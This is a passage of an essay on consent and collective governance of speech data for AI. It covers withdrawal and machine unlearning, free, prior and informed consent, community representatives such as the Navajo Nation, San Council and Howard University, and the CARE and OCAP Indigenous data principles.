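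She also concludes that people need collective and democratic institutions to govern data. This does not follow from the five steps alone, because the law could protect the others by restricting what people do with the model. A ban on automatically transcribing phone calls without a warrant would protect all 10,000 speakers, whoever made the recordings. Collective control over the data matters more where no such law exists, or where the group objects to something the law would never forbid, such as research into the group's origins.

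### Whose voice is it?

A liberal will reply that having an interest in someone's decision does not give other people the right to veto it. People have an interest in whom their neighbours sell a house to, but they have no right to block the sale. Similarly, a volunteer's voice belongs to the volunteer, and if 9,900 other speakers had a right to keep it out of a dataset, they would have considerable power over one person's life.

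Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, give this objection a careful form. They start with Peter, who posts online that he has inherited a risk of heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, is furious, because he had kept the same fact about himself secret. Munch and Mainz ask whether Carl's complaint could support a general duty not to share facts about oneself that reveal things about others. They argue that it could not:

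1. A duty is fair only if the people who bear it can, in general, find out what it requires.
2. What others can infer from a disclosure depends on what they already know and how well they reason.
3. The person making the disclosure usually has no way of finding this out.
4. So a general duty to prevent such inferences would be unfair.

Munch and Mainz add that if people had to answer for what others could infer about third parties from their disclosures, it would seem only fair that they also lose any complaint about what others infer about themselves. Someone who posted a holiday photo could not object if a viewer worked out from it that the poster had skin cancer. Munch and Mainz think both burdens are unfair, for the same reason. They allow that genes may be an exception, since everyone knows that relatives share them.

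Sharing a dialect is more like the genetic case than like most disclosures. The volunteers know that the project is meant to help a model recognise people who talk like them, so they don't have to guess what could be inferred from their recordings. But they probably can't foresee a police force buying the model five years later, so the argument from ignorance still largely applies to the uses that would do the most harm.

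A better reply is that the argument concerns what volunteers owe, but most of the responsibility lies with the developer. The developer decides whom to recruit, tests what the model can do and chooses the customers. Munch and Mainz similarly accept that owners of anonymised databases have a duty to guard against re-identification because they are in a position to learn about the risk. So even if a volunteer does nothing wrong by making a recording, the developer may still owe something to speakers who made none.

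The developer might meet the duty without giving them a veto, for example by refusing to sell the model for surveillance. A veto would also harm some speakers, since those who cannot type because of a disability may badly need the recogniser. The case for a collective decision is stronger where a people has its own government. Khani proposes in *Data repurposing, algorithmic bias and Indigenous privacy in the age of AI* that Canadian law require collective consent alongside individual consent for Indigenous data.

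### Taking a voice back out

Consent also has to be revocable. The Speech Accessibility Project tells data users to delete a participant's recordings on request, but HeardAI allows no withdrawal after submission. HeardAI's form explains that recordings go into datasets, models and products and are hard to separate from them.

HeardAI is at least candid, but the explanation is much more convincing for models than for datasets. The Illinois project shows that a steward can remove one person's recordings if it keeps track of whose they are. A trained model has no separate file for each person that could be deleted, because every recording has shifted the same parameters. Methods for removing the influence of particular training data are called machine unlearning.

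The most reliable way to remove withdrawn recordings from a model is full retraining, in which the developer deletes the recordings and trains a new model on everything else. Doing this for each withdrawal would be far too expensive for a model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio. But if a group's recordings were used only in fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the original model, which was not trained on them, and repeat only the fine-tuning. With a few hundred hours of speech, this is a modest job. A developer that cites the cost of retraining as a reason not to remove recordings should say whether it means full retraining or only repeating the fine-tuning.

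Sharded retraining reduces the computing needed to remove someone's data. Before training, the developer splits the data into, say, 20 equal shards, puts all of one person's recordings in the same shard, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only one of the 20 models, on about 5% of the data. The benefit shrinks as more people withdraw. If ten people in random shards withdraw, the developer has to retrain about eight models. Sharding also works poorly for small datasets. With 100 volunteers, each model would learn the dialect from only five people.

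Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model to approximate what full retraining would have produced. Ok, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, tried this on a speech recogniser fine-tuned on 100 English speakers, treating five of them as having withdrawn. They measured the word error rate (WER) on new sentences from those five. They also tested whether an attacker could use the model's internal activity to identify whether a speaker was in the training data. A score near 50% on this test is no better than guessing.

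| Model | WER, withdrawn speakers | Attack score, withdrawn speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 60.1% |
| Retrained without the five | 11.05% | 52.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61% | 64.4% |
| New method | 9.55% | 52.6% |

The retrained model still got nearly nine in ten of the five speakers' words right, although it was not trained on their recordings, because it had learned from 95 other people. Similarly, if a volunteer left the dialect project and the developer removed every trace of their recordings, the model would still recognise their speech.

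Withdrawal can restore some privacy. This matters most for medical datasets, where just knowing that someone took part may reveal a diagnosis. The new method hid participation about as well as retraining did, though the test used only one simple attack and five speakers. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the withdrawn speakers, left it unable to transcribe their speech and made their participation easier to detect.

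Some people might want the model to stop recognizing their speech. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which tests removing single speakers from a small version of Whisper, suggests that a person could ask for this to protect their privacy. But it would be a harsh consequence for someone with a speech disability who only wanted to withdraw their data, so a developer should ask people who withdraw whether they also want the model to stop recognizing their speech.

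Another obstacle is that most unlearning methods need the rest of the training data. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ren, Rammohan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer may have deleted this data or may not be allowed to pass it on. The EU's rule on correcting bias could cause this problem because it includes a duty to delete data. Ren and colleagues' method uses only the recordings that the person wants removed. It reduced the model's performance on those recordings to near chance, but also made the model somewhat less accurate on other speech.

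Approximate unlearning also may not last. The evidence comes mostly from language models, which researchers can test by asking about what the models were supposed to forget. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found that several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting. Prompts designed to extract the information still succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model with no protection.

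Further training can bring removed material back even when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten invented authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions about other authors. When the new questions had the same wording as the forgotten ones, the model began to give the forgotten names again. Rewording the material in many ways before removing it made this much less likely. They also describe a 2025 experiment by other researchers in which a model regained a deleted passage from a Harry Potter novel after training on general descriptions of the characters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites deliberate attacks that recovered more than 88% of the removed knowledge, and warns that anyone who downloads an open model can attempt such an attack.

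These results apply most directly to people who contribute writing, such as stories in a small language. A speech recogniser does not normally reproduce its training data, so traces of a voice may be harder to recover, or just harder to notice. For now, a developer can honestly promise to delete a person's recordings and repeat the fine-tuning without them, but it should not promise that an approximate method has permanently removed their influence. As with Whisper, no method can change copies that other people have already downloaded.

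## Who can say yes or no for a community?

A volunteer can agree to the use of their own voice, but not on behalf of everyone else whose speech the model will learn to recognise. A developer that wants the group's agreement has to find someone entitled to give it, which is fairly easy if the group is a nation with an elected council but much harder if it is everyone who speaks a dialect.

### Free, prior and informed consent

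The most developed rules on collective consent concern Indigenous peoples. The United Nations (2007) set them out in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which relies on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). FPIC means that a community agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, before the activity starts and with full information.

The Declaration is stricter about some activities than others. It rules out relocating a people, or storing hazardous materials on its land, without FPIC. Before a government passes a law that may affect a people, it must consult the people's own representatives "in order to obtain" their consent. Those words could mean that the government has to get consent, or only that it has to try.

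The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) explains what each part requires:

- Free: nobody threatens or manipulates the people, who choose their own representatives and help decide how the consultation will run.
- Prior: talks begin while the project is still being designed, and leave enough time for the people's own way of making decisions.
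- Informed: the people get accurate information, in a language they understand, about the project's purpose, scope, reversibility, possible harms and benefits.
- Consent: the people explicitly agree to each relevant part of the project, and can review the agreement later.

A developer that followed these rules would approach a community before deciding what the dataset was for or who would own it. The Expert Mechanism adds that individual members cannot give FPIC, because FPIC protects rights that a people holds collectively.

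FPIC is a duty of governments, and they cannot hand it over to a company. The Declaration is not a treaty, although the Expert Mechanism argues that it spells out rights that existing human rights treaties already contain. Many companies and banks have adopted FPIC policies, mostly for mines and other projects on Indigenous land.

The Declaration does not mention data, but it gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their oral traditions and literatures. A government that funded a speech dataset in an Indigenous language would therefore have good reason to seek FPIC. For a company that scrapes radio broadcasts, FPIC is usually a voluntary ethical standard. The CARE principles, a later statement, address Indigenous data more directly.

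### Consultation, approval and veto

People who argue about collective consent often mean different powers by it. In a consultation, the developer asks for the community's views and then decides for itself. If the developer needs the community's approval, it cannot start without it, though a government or court may be able to override a refusal. If the community has a veto, nobody can override its refusal.

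Courts have treated these powers differently. In the *Sara* case, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of its decision, although the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that this could discourage peoples from taking part. Canada's Supreme Court gave consent more weight in *Tsilhqot'in Nation* (2014), holding that once a people has a recognised right to control land, others need its consent to use that land. The Tsilhqot'in's right of approval is strong but falls short of a veto, because the government can override a refusal under strict conditions, including a compelling public purpose.

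The Expert Mechanism thinks that arguing about a "veto" mostly undermines FPIC. It endorses a sliding scale, under which a project needs consent if it is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives, land or resources. If this scale were applied to data, a developer would have to do little to test a model on a few volunteers, but much more to obtain an archive of sacred stories.

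How much authority a community organisation needs also depends on what it is refusing. It needs no special authority to keep its own archive closed or to stay out of a project, but it needs a great deal to stop willing members from recording themselves.

### The Navajo moratorium

The Navajo Nation has about as good a claim as any group to decide for its people. It is the largest tribe in the United States, with 399,494 enrolled citizens, an elected council and its own research review board. In 2002 it banned genetic research within its jurisdiction until the council had amended its research code. According to Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, officials consulted tribal leaders, traditional healers and Navajo people with scientific training before the ban. One of their main concerns was that the Nation had no policy for judging genetic studies.

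The ban was supposed to be temporary, but the policy that would end it is still unfinished after more than two decades. The Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024), a bill to revive the working group on the policy, provided for 14 voting members. Ten would come from the council, the health department, the review board and the existing group, and those ten would then choose a medicine person or spiritual adviser and three community representatives. The Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026), for a meeting that March, still listed "initial work plans" as new business and listed no names for the last four seats.

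Claw and colleagues surveyed 690 Navajo people in 2018 and 2019. Of those who answered the question, 63% had not known about the moratorium on genetic research. When asked whether to lift it, 36% said yes, 18% said no and 46% were unsure. But about 80% thought tribal oversight of genetic research was important. This is decent evidence that Navajo people want their government to make such decisions, but much weaker evidence that they support the moratorium. The moratorium also delays research that might benefit them. One respondent with several autoimmune diseases wondered whether they were hereditary or came from exposure to uranium, the sort of question genetic research might help answer.

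The survey was not a random sample, and it reached too few people living away from the Nation. Of its respondents, 76% lived mainly on the Nation, compared with 47% of Navajo people in the 2010 census. Members who live elsewhere are also the hardest for the Nation to govern, because the moratorium covers only research within its jurisdiction. A Navajo citizen in Phoenix could give blood to a study there, or record speech for a technology company.

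Spicer (2026) explains in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* that it is unclear who should approve research on tribal citizens. The 36 people at the workshop saw solidarity as a basic reason for tribes to review research on their citizens wherever they live. This would protect each tribe's shared interests, but it could be unwieldy because a city hospital might treat citizens of dozens of tribes, and each tribe could have different rules.

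### The San Code and the Sanger dispute

Some peoples, such as the San of southern Africa, have a representative council but no government of their own. About 130,000 San live across five countries. In South Africa, three San groups wrote a code for researchers with help from the South African San Institute and an EU-funded project, according to Social Science Space's *Research Ethics*. The San Council launched the code in March 2017.

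Under the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017), the San Council manages the process from the first idea for a project through approval to publication. In the code, the San complain that genomics researchers avoided their leaders, and warn researchers not to assume approval. If researchers break the code, the San can refuse to work with their institution again, and in extreme cases may list them in a published "black book".

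Researchers may not know who is entitled to give or refuse consent for a community. Stasja Koot, who has studied San land claims, criticises research codes in Down To Earth's *The San people of southern Africa*. One of Koot's colleagues met "dubious gatekeepers" who claimed to represent a community and wanted to dictate whom she could interview. Many San do not know that the codes exist. San people's interests also differ. In Namibia, wildlife management can bring some people tourism jobs, while others complain of restrictions on hunting and farming.

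Koot would put more weight on long relationships between researchers and the people they study. Such trust is valuable, but the Havasupai also trusted an anthropologist who had known them for decades. The criticisms are a good reason to check whom a council speaks for, but not to bypass it.

The Nama, an Indigenous people distinct from the San, had little visible part in a dispute over their own DNA that became public in 2019. Whistleblowers alleged that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics laboratory, planned to sell a research tool based on African samples. Grens's *Sanger Institute Accused of Misusing African DNA Samples* reported that this would have violated Sanger's agreements with the African scientists who collected them. Stellenbosch University in South Africa had supplied the Nama DNA on the understanding that Sanger would use it only for research. The university told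 Sanger to return the samples and data, according to TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019).

The Wellcome Sanger Institute denied the allegations in *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*. It said that it had not pursued an employee's commercial proposal, that a barrister had found no wrongdoing, and that intellectual property lawyers had found no breach of contract. Malherbe and Harriman, of Stellenbosch and the University of Sussex, have since written that Sanger did use the tissue for commercial purposes.

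Even if Sanger is right that it kept to its contracts, that doesn't show whether the Nama would have agreed to a commercial product. Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study* reports that Stellenbosch said it had contacted the communities "early on" after the whistleblowers came forward. The samples had left the country well before then. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) would have required asking the communities before anyone proposed a product.

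### Project Elevate Black Voices

Speakers of African American English (AAE) have no government or council that a developer could ask for consent. They are also not an Indigenous people under the Declaration, so the developer has no FPIC procedure to follow. But speech recognisers often work worse for Black Americans than for white Americans, and more data might correct this.

Google could not easily improve its speech technology for African American English (AAE) with recordings from its own products. In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Heldreth (2023) explains that many Black users had learned to switch away from AAE when talking to a device, so the recordings rarely contained natural AAE. Google's privacy policies also limited what it could use. It therefore started Project Elevate Black Voices with Howard University, a historically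 Black university in Washington, D.C.

Howard's team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed culture, technology and AI. At the end of each event, the team invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. Howard University reports that the project collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states.

Howard owns the dataset and controls the licensing. Google paid for the project, provided infrastructure and received a licence to use the data commercially. Apart from Google, Howard first opened the dataset only to researchers and institutions within historically Black colleges and universities. It said it would consider other applicants later and give priority to those whose work fitted values such as inclusivity and empowerment.

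Heldreth justifies Howard University's role by pointing to its linguists, its understanding of Black Americans across the country, and its history of making Black people feel comfortable being themselves. The people leading the collection also belonged to the community, unlike many of the outside vendors that companies had used before. These are good reasons to trust Howard with the recordings, but they do not show that it can consent on behalf of speakers of African American English, who did not choose it and cannot replace its leaders.

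Howard does not need much authority for most of what it does, because the contributors volunteered and anyone who dislikes the terms can stay away or support a different dataset. It needs more when a decision affects speakers who never took part, such as whether to license the recordings to a company that monitors phone calls. Neither Howard's announcement nor Google's describes a way for those speakers to challenge such a decision.

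A developer may also choose whichever representative suits it. Google picked its partner, funded the work and announced before the recording events that it would get a commercial licence. Contributors could accept this or stay away. Restricting access to historically Black institutions protects the data, but it also initially kept the dataset from Google's competitors. Still, the arrangement was far better than sending contract workers out with $5 gift cards, and ownership gives Howard real power over every user of the data except Google.

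### Language communities and data communities

Melissa Omino, who directs a centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Kenya, draws a distinction that helps describe Howard's position. In a panel discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025), she distinguished the language community, which has spoken and preserved an African language, often despite historical disadvantage, from the data community, the African AI developers who turn that language into datasets.

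Developers and speakers both contribute and deserve a say, but their interests can differ. Developers may want funding, publications and wide use of their work, while speakers may care more about who hears their stories. A developer who speaks the language belongs to both communities and may easily assume that other speakers share their views. A local partner therefore does not necessarily represent the community. Deshni Govender, a South African lawyer on the same panel, warned that extraction also happens within African countries "under the guise of the open collaboration concept".

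Omino proposes that anyone who wants language data should consult the community before asking individuals to sign. The community could also veto harmful applications, and nobody could sell the data to a third party without asking the community again. She regards this as ownership, which gives a community much more power than consent alone. But her proposal needs a body that can exercise the veto, and a language with millions of speakers may not have one.

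### Speakers who may not want to be identified

An election requires a way to tell who can vote, but for some groups a list of members would be dangerous. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Calgary and Meta, discusses this problem for queer speakers.

Queer speakers have reason to want better data. An earlier study of several speech models found that none worked best for people who gave their gender as "other", but it had only 8 to 86 such speakers per language, so the result is preliminary. Queer speakers also have reason to be wary, because people have claimed to build AI "gaydar" that detects whether someone is queer, and a labelled collection of queer voices might help such efforts. Even a routine question about gender can out a non-binary speaker.

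Sheppard and colleagues propose a framework with four phases. The project first defines its community and asks who might be left out. Members then decide together what kind of speech to collect, who may use it and how to store it. Next they work out how people can take part, for example by recording, annotating or organising, and how the project will pay or credit them. Finally, each person decides how involved to be and whether to withdraw their data. Later phases can lead the group to revisit earlier decisions. For instance, it may have to reconsider making the dataset public if being identified would put some speakers in danger.

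These questions are sensible, but nobody has yet used the framework to build a dataset. The framework also leaves open who settles a disagreement. If most members want to publish the recordings and a few fear being outed, a majority vote would put the risk on the people with the most to lose. It would be safer to let each speaker decide about their own recordings and let the group restrict access further if publication would endanger people who had not taken part.

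Recruitment can distort the group's views too. Sheppard and colleagues note that Queer in AI, an obvious network to approach, consists mostly of English speakers from richer countries. They advise projects to state whom they do not represent. One project on AI in mental health plans to consult queer people through repeated anonymous surveys, which would let them influence decisions without coming out. But anonymity makes it hard to check who is answering.

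Outsiders can also misrepresent a group by being cautious. In StammerTalk, a Chinese project run by and for people who stutter, community members wanted to make their recordings public, so an outsider who assumed that every vulnerable group wants secrecy would have been wrong.

### How to judge a representative

A developer can put four questions to any body that offers to speak for a group:

- Mandate: did the members choose this body, or clearly accept it, for this kind of decision?
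- Accountability: can they find out what it agreed to, and replace its leaders?
- Room for dissent: can members object without being punished, and will the developer hear their objections?
- Exit: can members keep their own data out if the body agrees, and may they still contribute elsewhere if it refuses?

Exit cannot make up for a lack of accountability, because a model can learn a dialect without the people who opted out.

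The Expert Mechanism recommends that written agreements record diverging opinions and conditions, which matters most when a community is divided. This could lead to better terms and a more honest account of the community's views. For example, if many speakers accept research but oppose commercial use, the body deciding for the community can agree to research alone.

Leaders may also use collective control for their own benefit, which is known as elite capture. The Nigerian-born geneticist Charles Rotimi, quoted by NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, questioned whether restrictions on sharing African genetic data protect communities or "ethicists and scientists". His suspicion is reasonable, but developers also benefit when nobody can refuse them. Publishing what the body that decides for the community and its leaders receive from the deal is a better safeguard than abandoning collective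 control.

Publicity would also make it harder for a developer to shop around for a representative who will say yes. Before negotiating, the developer could announce whom it plans to deal with and invite other organisations to object. If one body has already refused, the developer should have to explain why it is talking to another.

How much authority a body needs should depend on what it is deciding. When a body's right to speak for a community is in doubt, its consent is more dangerous than its refusal because consent is harder to reverse. The Navajo Nation can lift its moratorium, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer should therefore ask such a body for something limited, such as a research licence that expires. The developer should take a refusal from that body seriously, but the refusal should not bind speakers who badly need the technology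 and want to record themselves.

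## What do Indigenous data principles require?

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) mostly concerns how outsiders approach an Indigenous people before a project. It gives less guidance on how the data should be handled in the decades afterwards. Indigenous organisations have been writing principles for this since the 1990s. Their movement is called Indigenous data sovereignty, after a people's claim to govern data about themselves, their lands and their culture.

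The movement uses the word "data" broadly. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) counts oral histories, health records, commercial records and information about land and wildlife as data, whoever collected them. A speech dataset falls within this definition.

### From OCAP to CARE

First Nations in Canada set out the earliest of these principles in the late 1990s as OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership means a First Nation collectively owns its information, much as a person owns their personal information. Control means the First Nation decides how others study it. Access means it can see information about itself, no matter who holds that information. Possession means it physically holds the data. This may matter most in practice, because whoever has the only copy can often ignore the other three principles.

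OCAP was a response to a research culture in which data belonged to the researcher who collected it. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which owns the OCAP trademark, now runs its own health and education surveys. It provides access to the unpublished records through its own data centre, as Carroll, Herczog and colleagues explain in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (2021).

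Networks in other countries faced a related problem, with governments and other outside institutions holding most of the data about their peoples. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network in New Zealand, published principles in 2018 that cover authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. The Maiam nayri Wingara collective issued a statement for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples the same year. The US Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network wrote principles for tribes, which have their own governments and need data to run them.

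On 8 November 2018, members of these networks and other researchers met in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft global principles for Indigenous data. Stephanie Russo Carroll of the University of Arizona and Maui Hudson of the University of Waikato led the workshop. The organisers had compared Indigenous frameworks with mainstream ones, including the FAIR principles for scientific data. Both dealt with the qualities of the data, but the Indigenous frameworks put more emphasis on the people the data described and the purpose it served. The participants thought the mainstream frameworks covered the qualities of the data well enough, so they wrote about people and purpose.

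The result was CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) divides each principle into three parts:

| Principle | Part | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | C1. Inclusive development and innovation | Governments and institutions help Indigenous communities use data for their own development |
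| | C2. Improved governance and citizen engagement | Data helps communities plan services and understand outsiders' policies |
| | C3. Equitable outcomes | Communities get a fair share of any value that comes from the data |
| Authority to control | A1. Recognizing rights and interests | Peoples have collective and individual rights to FPIC over collection and use |
| | A2. Data for governance | Peoples can get the data they need to govern themselves |
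| | A3. Governance of data | Peoples set their own rules and help lead decisions about storage and access |
| Responsibility | R1. Positive relationships | Users of the data build respect and trust, as the people concerned define them |
| | R2. Expanding capability and capacity | Users help communities build data skills, a workforce and infrastructure |
| | R3. Indigenous languages and worldviews | Communities get resources to create data in their own languages and on their own terms |
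| Ethics | E1. Minimizing harm and maximizing benefit | The people concerned judge the harms and benefits, and the data does not stigmatise them |
| | E2. Justice | Decisions include the community's representatives and address imbalances of power |
| | E3. Future use | Stewards plan for later uses and harms, and record the data's origin, purpose and limits |

CARE has no equivalent of OCAP's possession principle. A university or company can hold the data and still comply, as long as the people the data is about have real authority over it. This makes CARE easier than OCAP for outsiders to adopt, but it also leaves communities more dependent on the outsiders' good faith.

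### Where CARE and FAIR conflict

FAIR, which dates from 2016, stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Findable data has a permanent identifier and a searchable description. Accessible data can be retrieved by a standard method, which may include a login. Interoperable data uses common formats, so that people can combine it with other data. Reusable data comes with a clear licence and a record of its origin. A dataset could meet all four conditions even if nobody had asked the people it describes for permission.

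FAIR and CARE are compatible in many ways. Carroll and Herczog's team point out that FAIR data does not have to be open. A community could restrict access to its recordings and still publish a good catalogue entry that lists whom to ask. Good documentation also makes CARE easier to follow, since a steward can't consult a people without knowing whose data it holds.

FAIR and CARE differ on automation and timing. FAIR is meant to let software find and combine data with little human help, while under CARE a program may have to wait for a council's decision. A FAIR dataset usually has a licence that its publisher chose at the start, but CARE requires stewards to consider harms that appear later. Even a catalogue entry can be a problem if it reveals the location of a ceremony that the community keeps private.

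The conflict is sharper with open-data policies. Carroll and Garba's team compared CARE with the Open Data Charter, a set of principles for governments, and found that of CARE's principles, the charter directly addressed only collective benefit. The charter says data should be "open by default", but Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Indigenous data should be "as open as determined by Indigenous communities". Keeping data closed requires a justification under the charter, while opening it requires the community's agreement under CARE. The difference is large for language recordings because publication is permanent.

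### CARE in a fine-tuning project

Suppose a company wants 200 hours of speech from an Indigenous people of 30,000 with an elected council and a small language centre. It plans to use the recordings to fine-tune a speech recogniser that works badly in their language. CARE's text does not mention model training or model weights (the parameters that training produces), so applying it here takes some interpretation.

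At the collection stage, the company would go to the council before deciding what to record. FPIC under A1 extends to the rules for collection, so the council would help write them. The council might want a tool for transcribing clinic visits, which needs different recordings from a voice assistant. Each speaker would also consent individually, since A1 covers both individual and collective rights. The company would pay for the work and train people at the language centre to do some of it. For each recording, it would note the dialect, the agreed purpose and any restrictions. The company would not comply if it recruited 200 speakers through a freelancing website and told the council afterwards, even if every speaker had signed a well-written consent form.

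While the recordings are in storage, the council should have a complete copy in a format its staff can use and a say in every request for access, not just a promise that it can ask for things. The company could store the recordings on its servers if the council agreed, though under OCAP the people would hold them. If some elders had told stories that only certain families may hear, the steward would keep those separate and might leave them out of training.

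Training would comply if it stayed within the agreed purpose. The company would also keep the original model so that it could repeat the fine-tuning after a withdrawal. It should not add the 200 hours to the general pool of audio for its next flagship model, because nobody could then trace what they contributed. Under E1, speakers of the language would also help decide what counts as a good result in testing. The company would then publish evidence of how the work had benefited the community, because under the responsibility principle such evidence should be openly available.

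Releasing the weights is the hardest step. Once anyone can download them, the council loses most of its authority over how people use the model. But an open release can also bring collective benefit, since a local developer could build a dictation app without asking the company. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age*, Meta's representative made a similar argument at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, presenting open-source models as a way for communities to adapt and control their own language technology.

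The council and the company could each reasonably prefer either course. CARE permits open weights only if the council makes that decision separately, after someone has explained that it is irreversible. An agreement to "research and development" signed two years earlier would not be enough. The council might instead have the language centre host the model and give approved users access, or release the weights under a licence with conditions. If the council chose an open release, the published description of the model should still include where the speech came from and what the community had agreed to.

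E3 applies most directly to later reuse. If a call-centre firm asked for the recordings to build speaker identification, the steward would check the recorded purpose, see that it did not cover this use, and go back to the council. The steward would do the same if the company wanted the data for a new product of its own. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) extends CARE to previously collected data, so the company could not avoid the process by buying a 1960s radio archive in the same language.

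The council would have to handle all these requests, possibly with only a few overworked staff, so the original agreement should include money for their time. Otherwise the company could meet the formal requirements while the council approved requests it had no time to read.

### Labels, a provenance standard and national models

When data changes hands, the next user can follow these principles only if they know whose data it is and what conditions apply. Local Contexts, an organisation that makes labelling tools for communities and institutions, provides Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels for this purpose. These are digital tags that a community attaches to the record of a song, photograph or recording. A label might mark a recording as non-commercial, or as something only women should hear. Biocultural Labels do the same for genetic and biological data.

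Jane Anderson, a co-founder of Local Contexts, came to this work after seeing outsiders become the legal owners of Indigenous photographs, films and sound recordings. Catalogues listed the outsiders' names and often omitted the community's. Labels put the community back in the record without requiring a change in copyright law. Institutions including the US Library of Congress use them.

Only a community can apply a Label. An institution that thinks it has Indigenous data but has not yet worked out the details with the right people can apply a Notice instead, as O'Brien, Duerr and colleagues (2024) explain in *Earth Science Data Repositories*. Labels have no legal force of their own. They are also stored in the metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies a file, so a developer who scrapes only the audio will not collect them.

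A new technical standard is meant to make records of data's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has changed, more consistent. The engineering body IEEE (2025) published its *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* in November 2025, more than five years after approving the project. According to the abstract, the standard covers how to describe provenance and embed it digitally so that later users can identify the data, connect it to a people and a place, and share benefits where appropriate.

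The standard was written partly with AI in mind. It covers "data actors", a term that includes devices, applications and algorithms as well as people, and it makes the humans in charge responsible for what the machines do with the data. The Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025) quotes Carroll, who chaired the working group, calling provenance "the first step". That seems right, because a developer could keep complete provenance records and still train on data from a people who had refused permission.

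Some countries have gone further and written rules for particular institutions. New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large research database of linked records about people, has an access protocol called Ngā Tikanga Paihere, which draws on Māori concepts and values. In 2021, Carroll and colleagues cited it as an example of following CARE and FAIR together. New Zealand also has a broader Māori Data Governance Model, and Australia has a framework for governing Indigenous data. Individual peoples have their own rules too. The Karuk Tribe in the United States, for example, has a policy on research collaborations. National rules have a practical advantage over CARE because an official who controls access to a database can turn an applicant away.

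### Who has adopted the principles?

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which publishes the CARE principles and so is not a neutral judge, wrote in 2025 that they had informed policies at many institutions and governments. *CARE Principles*, from Australia's research data body, ARDC, also tells researchers to consider them. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* gives similar guidance, though publishing advice is much easier than changing who controls a dataset.

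O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed account of what adopting CARE in practice would take. About 40 people from a network of Earth science data organisations and 17 from an Indigenous data governance group spent three years working out what CARE would mean for repositories, the archives where scientists deposit data. They began with several hundred tasks that repositories perform and narrowed the list to 30 or 40. Even a suggestion as simple as adding TK badges involved several jobs, such as finding out which badges belonged on which data, checking whether the catalogue had a place for them, and displaying them on a website.

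The group also identified reasons adoption is slow. The bodies that certify repositories do not require the duties CARE would add. Researchers usually deposit data near the end of a project, when it is too late to consult anyone about collection. Repository staff may not even know that their data concerns Indigenous peoples. These findings come from discussions among practitioners, not from a count of compliant repositories. The obstacles should be at least as serious for an AI developer that downloads data from such a repository.

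Funders could do more because they are involved when researchers plan a project. But in November 2025, Carroll was still describing a lack of policies on Indigenous data sovereignty at research institutions and nationally in the United States.

Evidence about AI developers is thinner and comes largely from the companies themselves. Microsoft describes working with the Government of Nunavut, in northern Canada, to adapt open-weight language models to Inuktitut, an Inuit language. Inbal Becker-Reshef, quoted in the company's account, says that working closely with the government was critical to earning its trust in the models. This sounds like a much better process than scraping. But Nunavut's government represents all residents, most of whom are Inuit, so its agreement is not quite the same as an Inuit organisation's. Judging the project by the CARE principles would require knowing who controls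 the data and the adapted models.

### Indigenous data commons in 2026

Microsoft is also involved in the largest recent effort to help communities govern language data themselves. In June 2026 it launched an incubator for Indigenous data commons with UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and The GovLab (a research centre in New York). A data commons is a dataset that a community governs collectively, deciding who may use it and making sure the community shares in the benefits.

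The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes an incubator whose applicants had to be Indigenous-led, show support from a community or institution, and commit to sharing benefits with Indigenous communities. A panel of Indigenous experts would choose five or six teams, which would get an in-person meeting and then six months of workshops and mentoring. UNESCO's Guilherme Canela de Souza Godoi described the aim as helping communities "steward their own linguistic and cultural resources".

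The GovLab (2026) reported that the incubator received 180 applications from more than 50 countries and had places for about 3% of applicants. This is good evidence that many Indigenous groups want to run such projects and lack the means. The incubator helps teams write better proposals, which they then present to possible funders, but it doesn't create data commons or pay to run them. In September the three organisers invited funders and Indigenous data experts to a lunch in New York to discuss how to pay for more projects.

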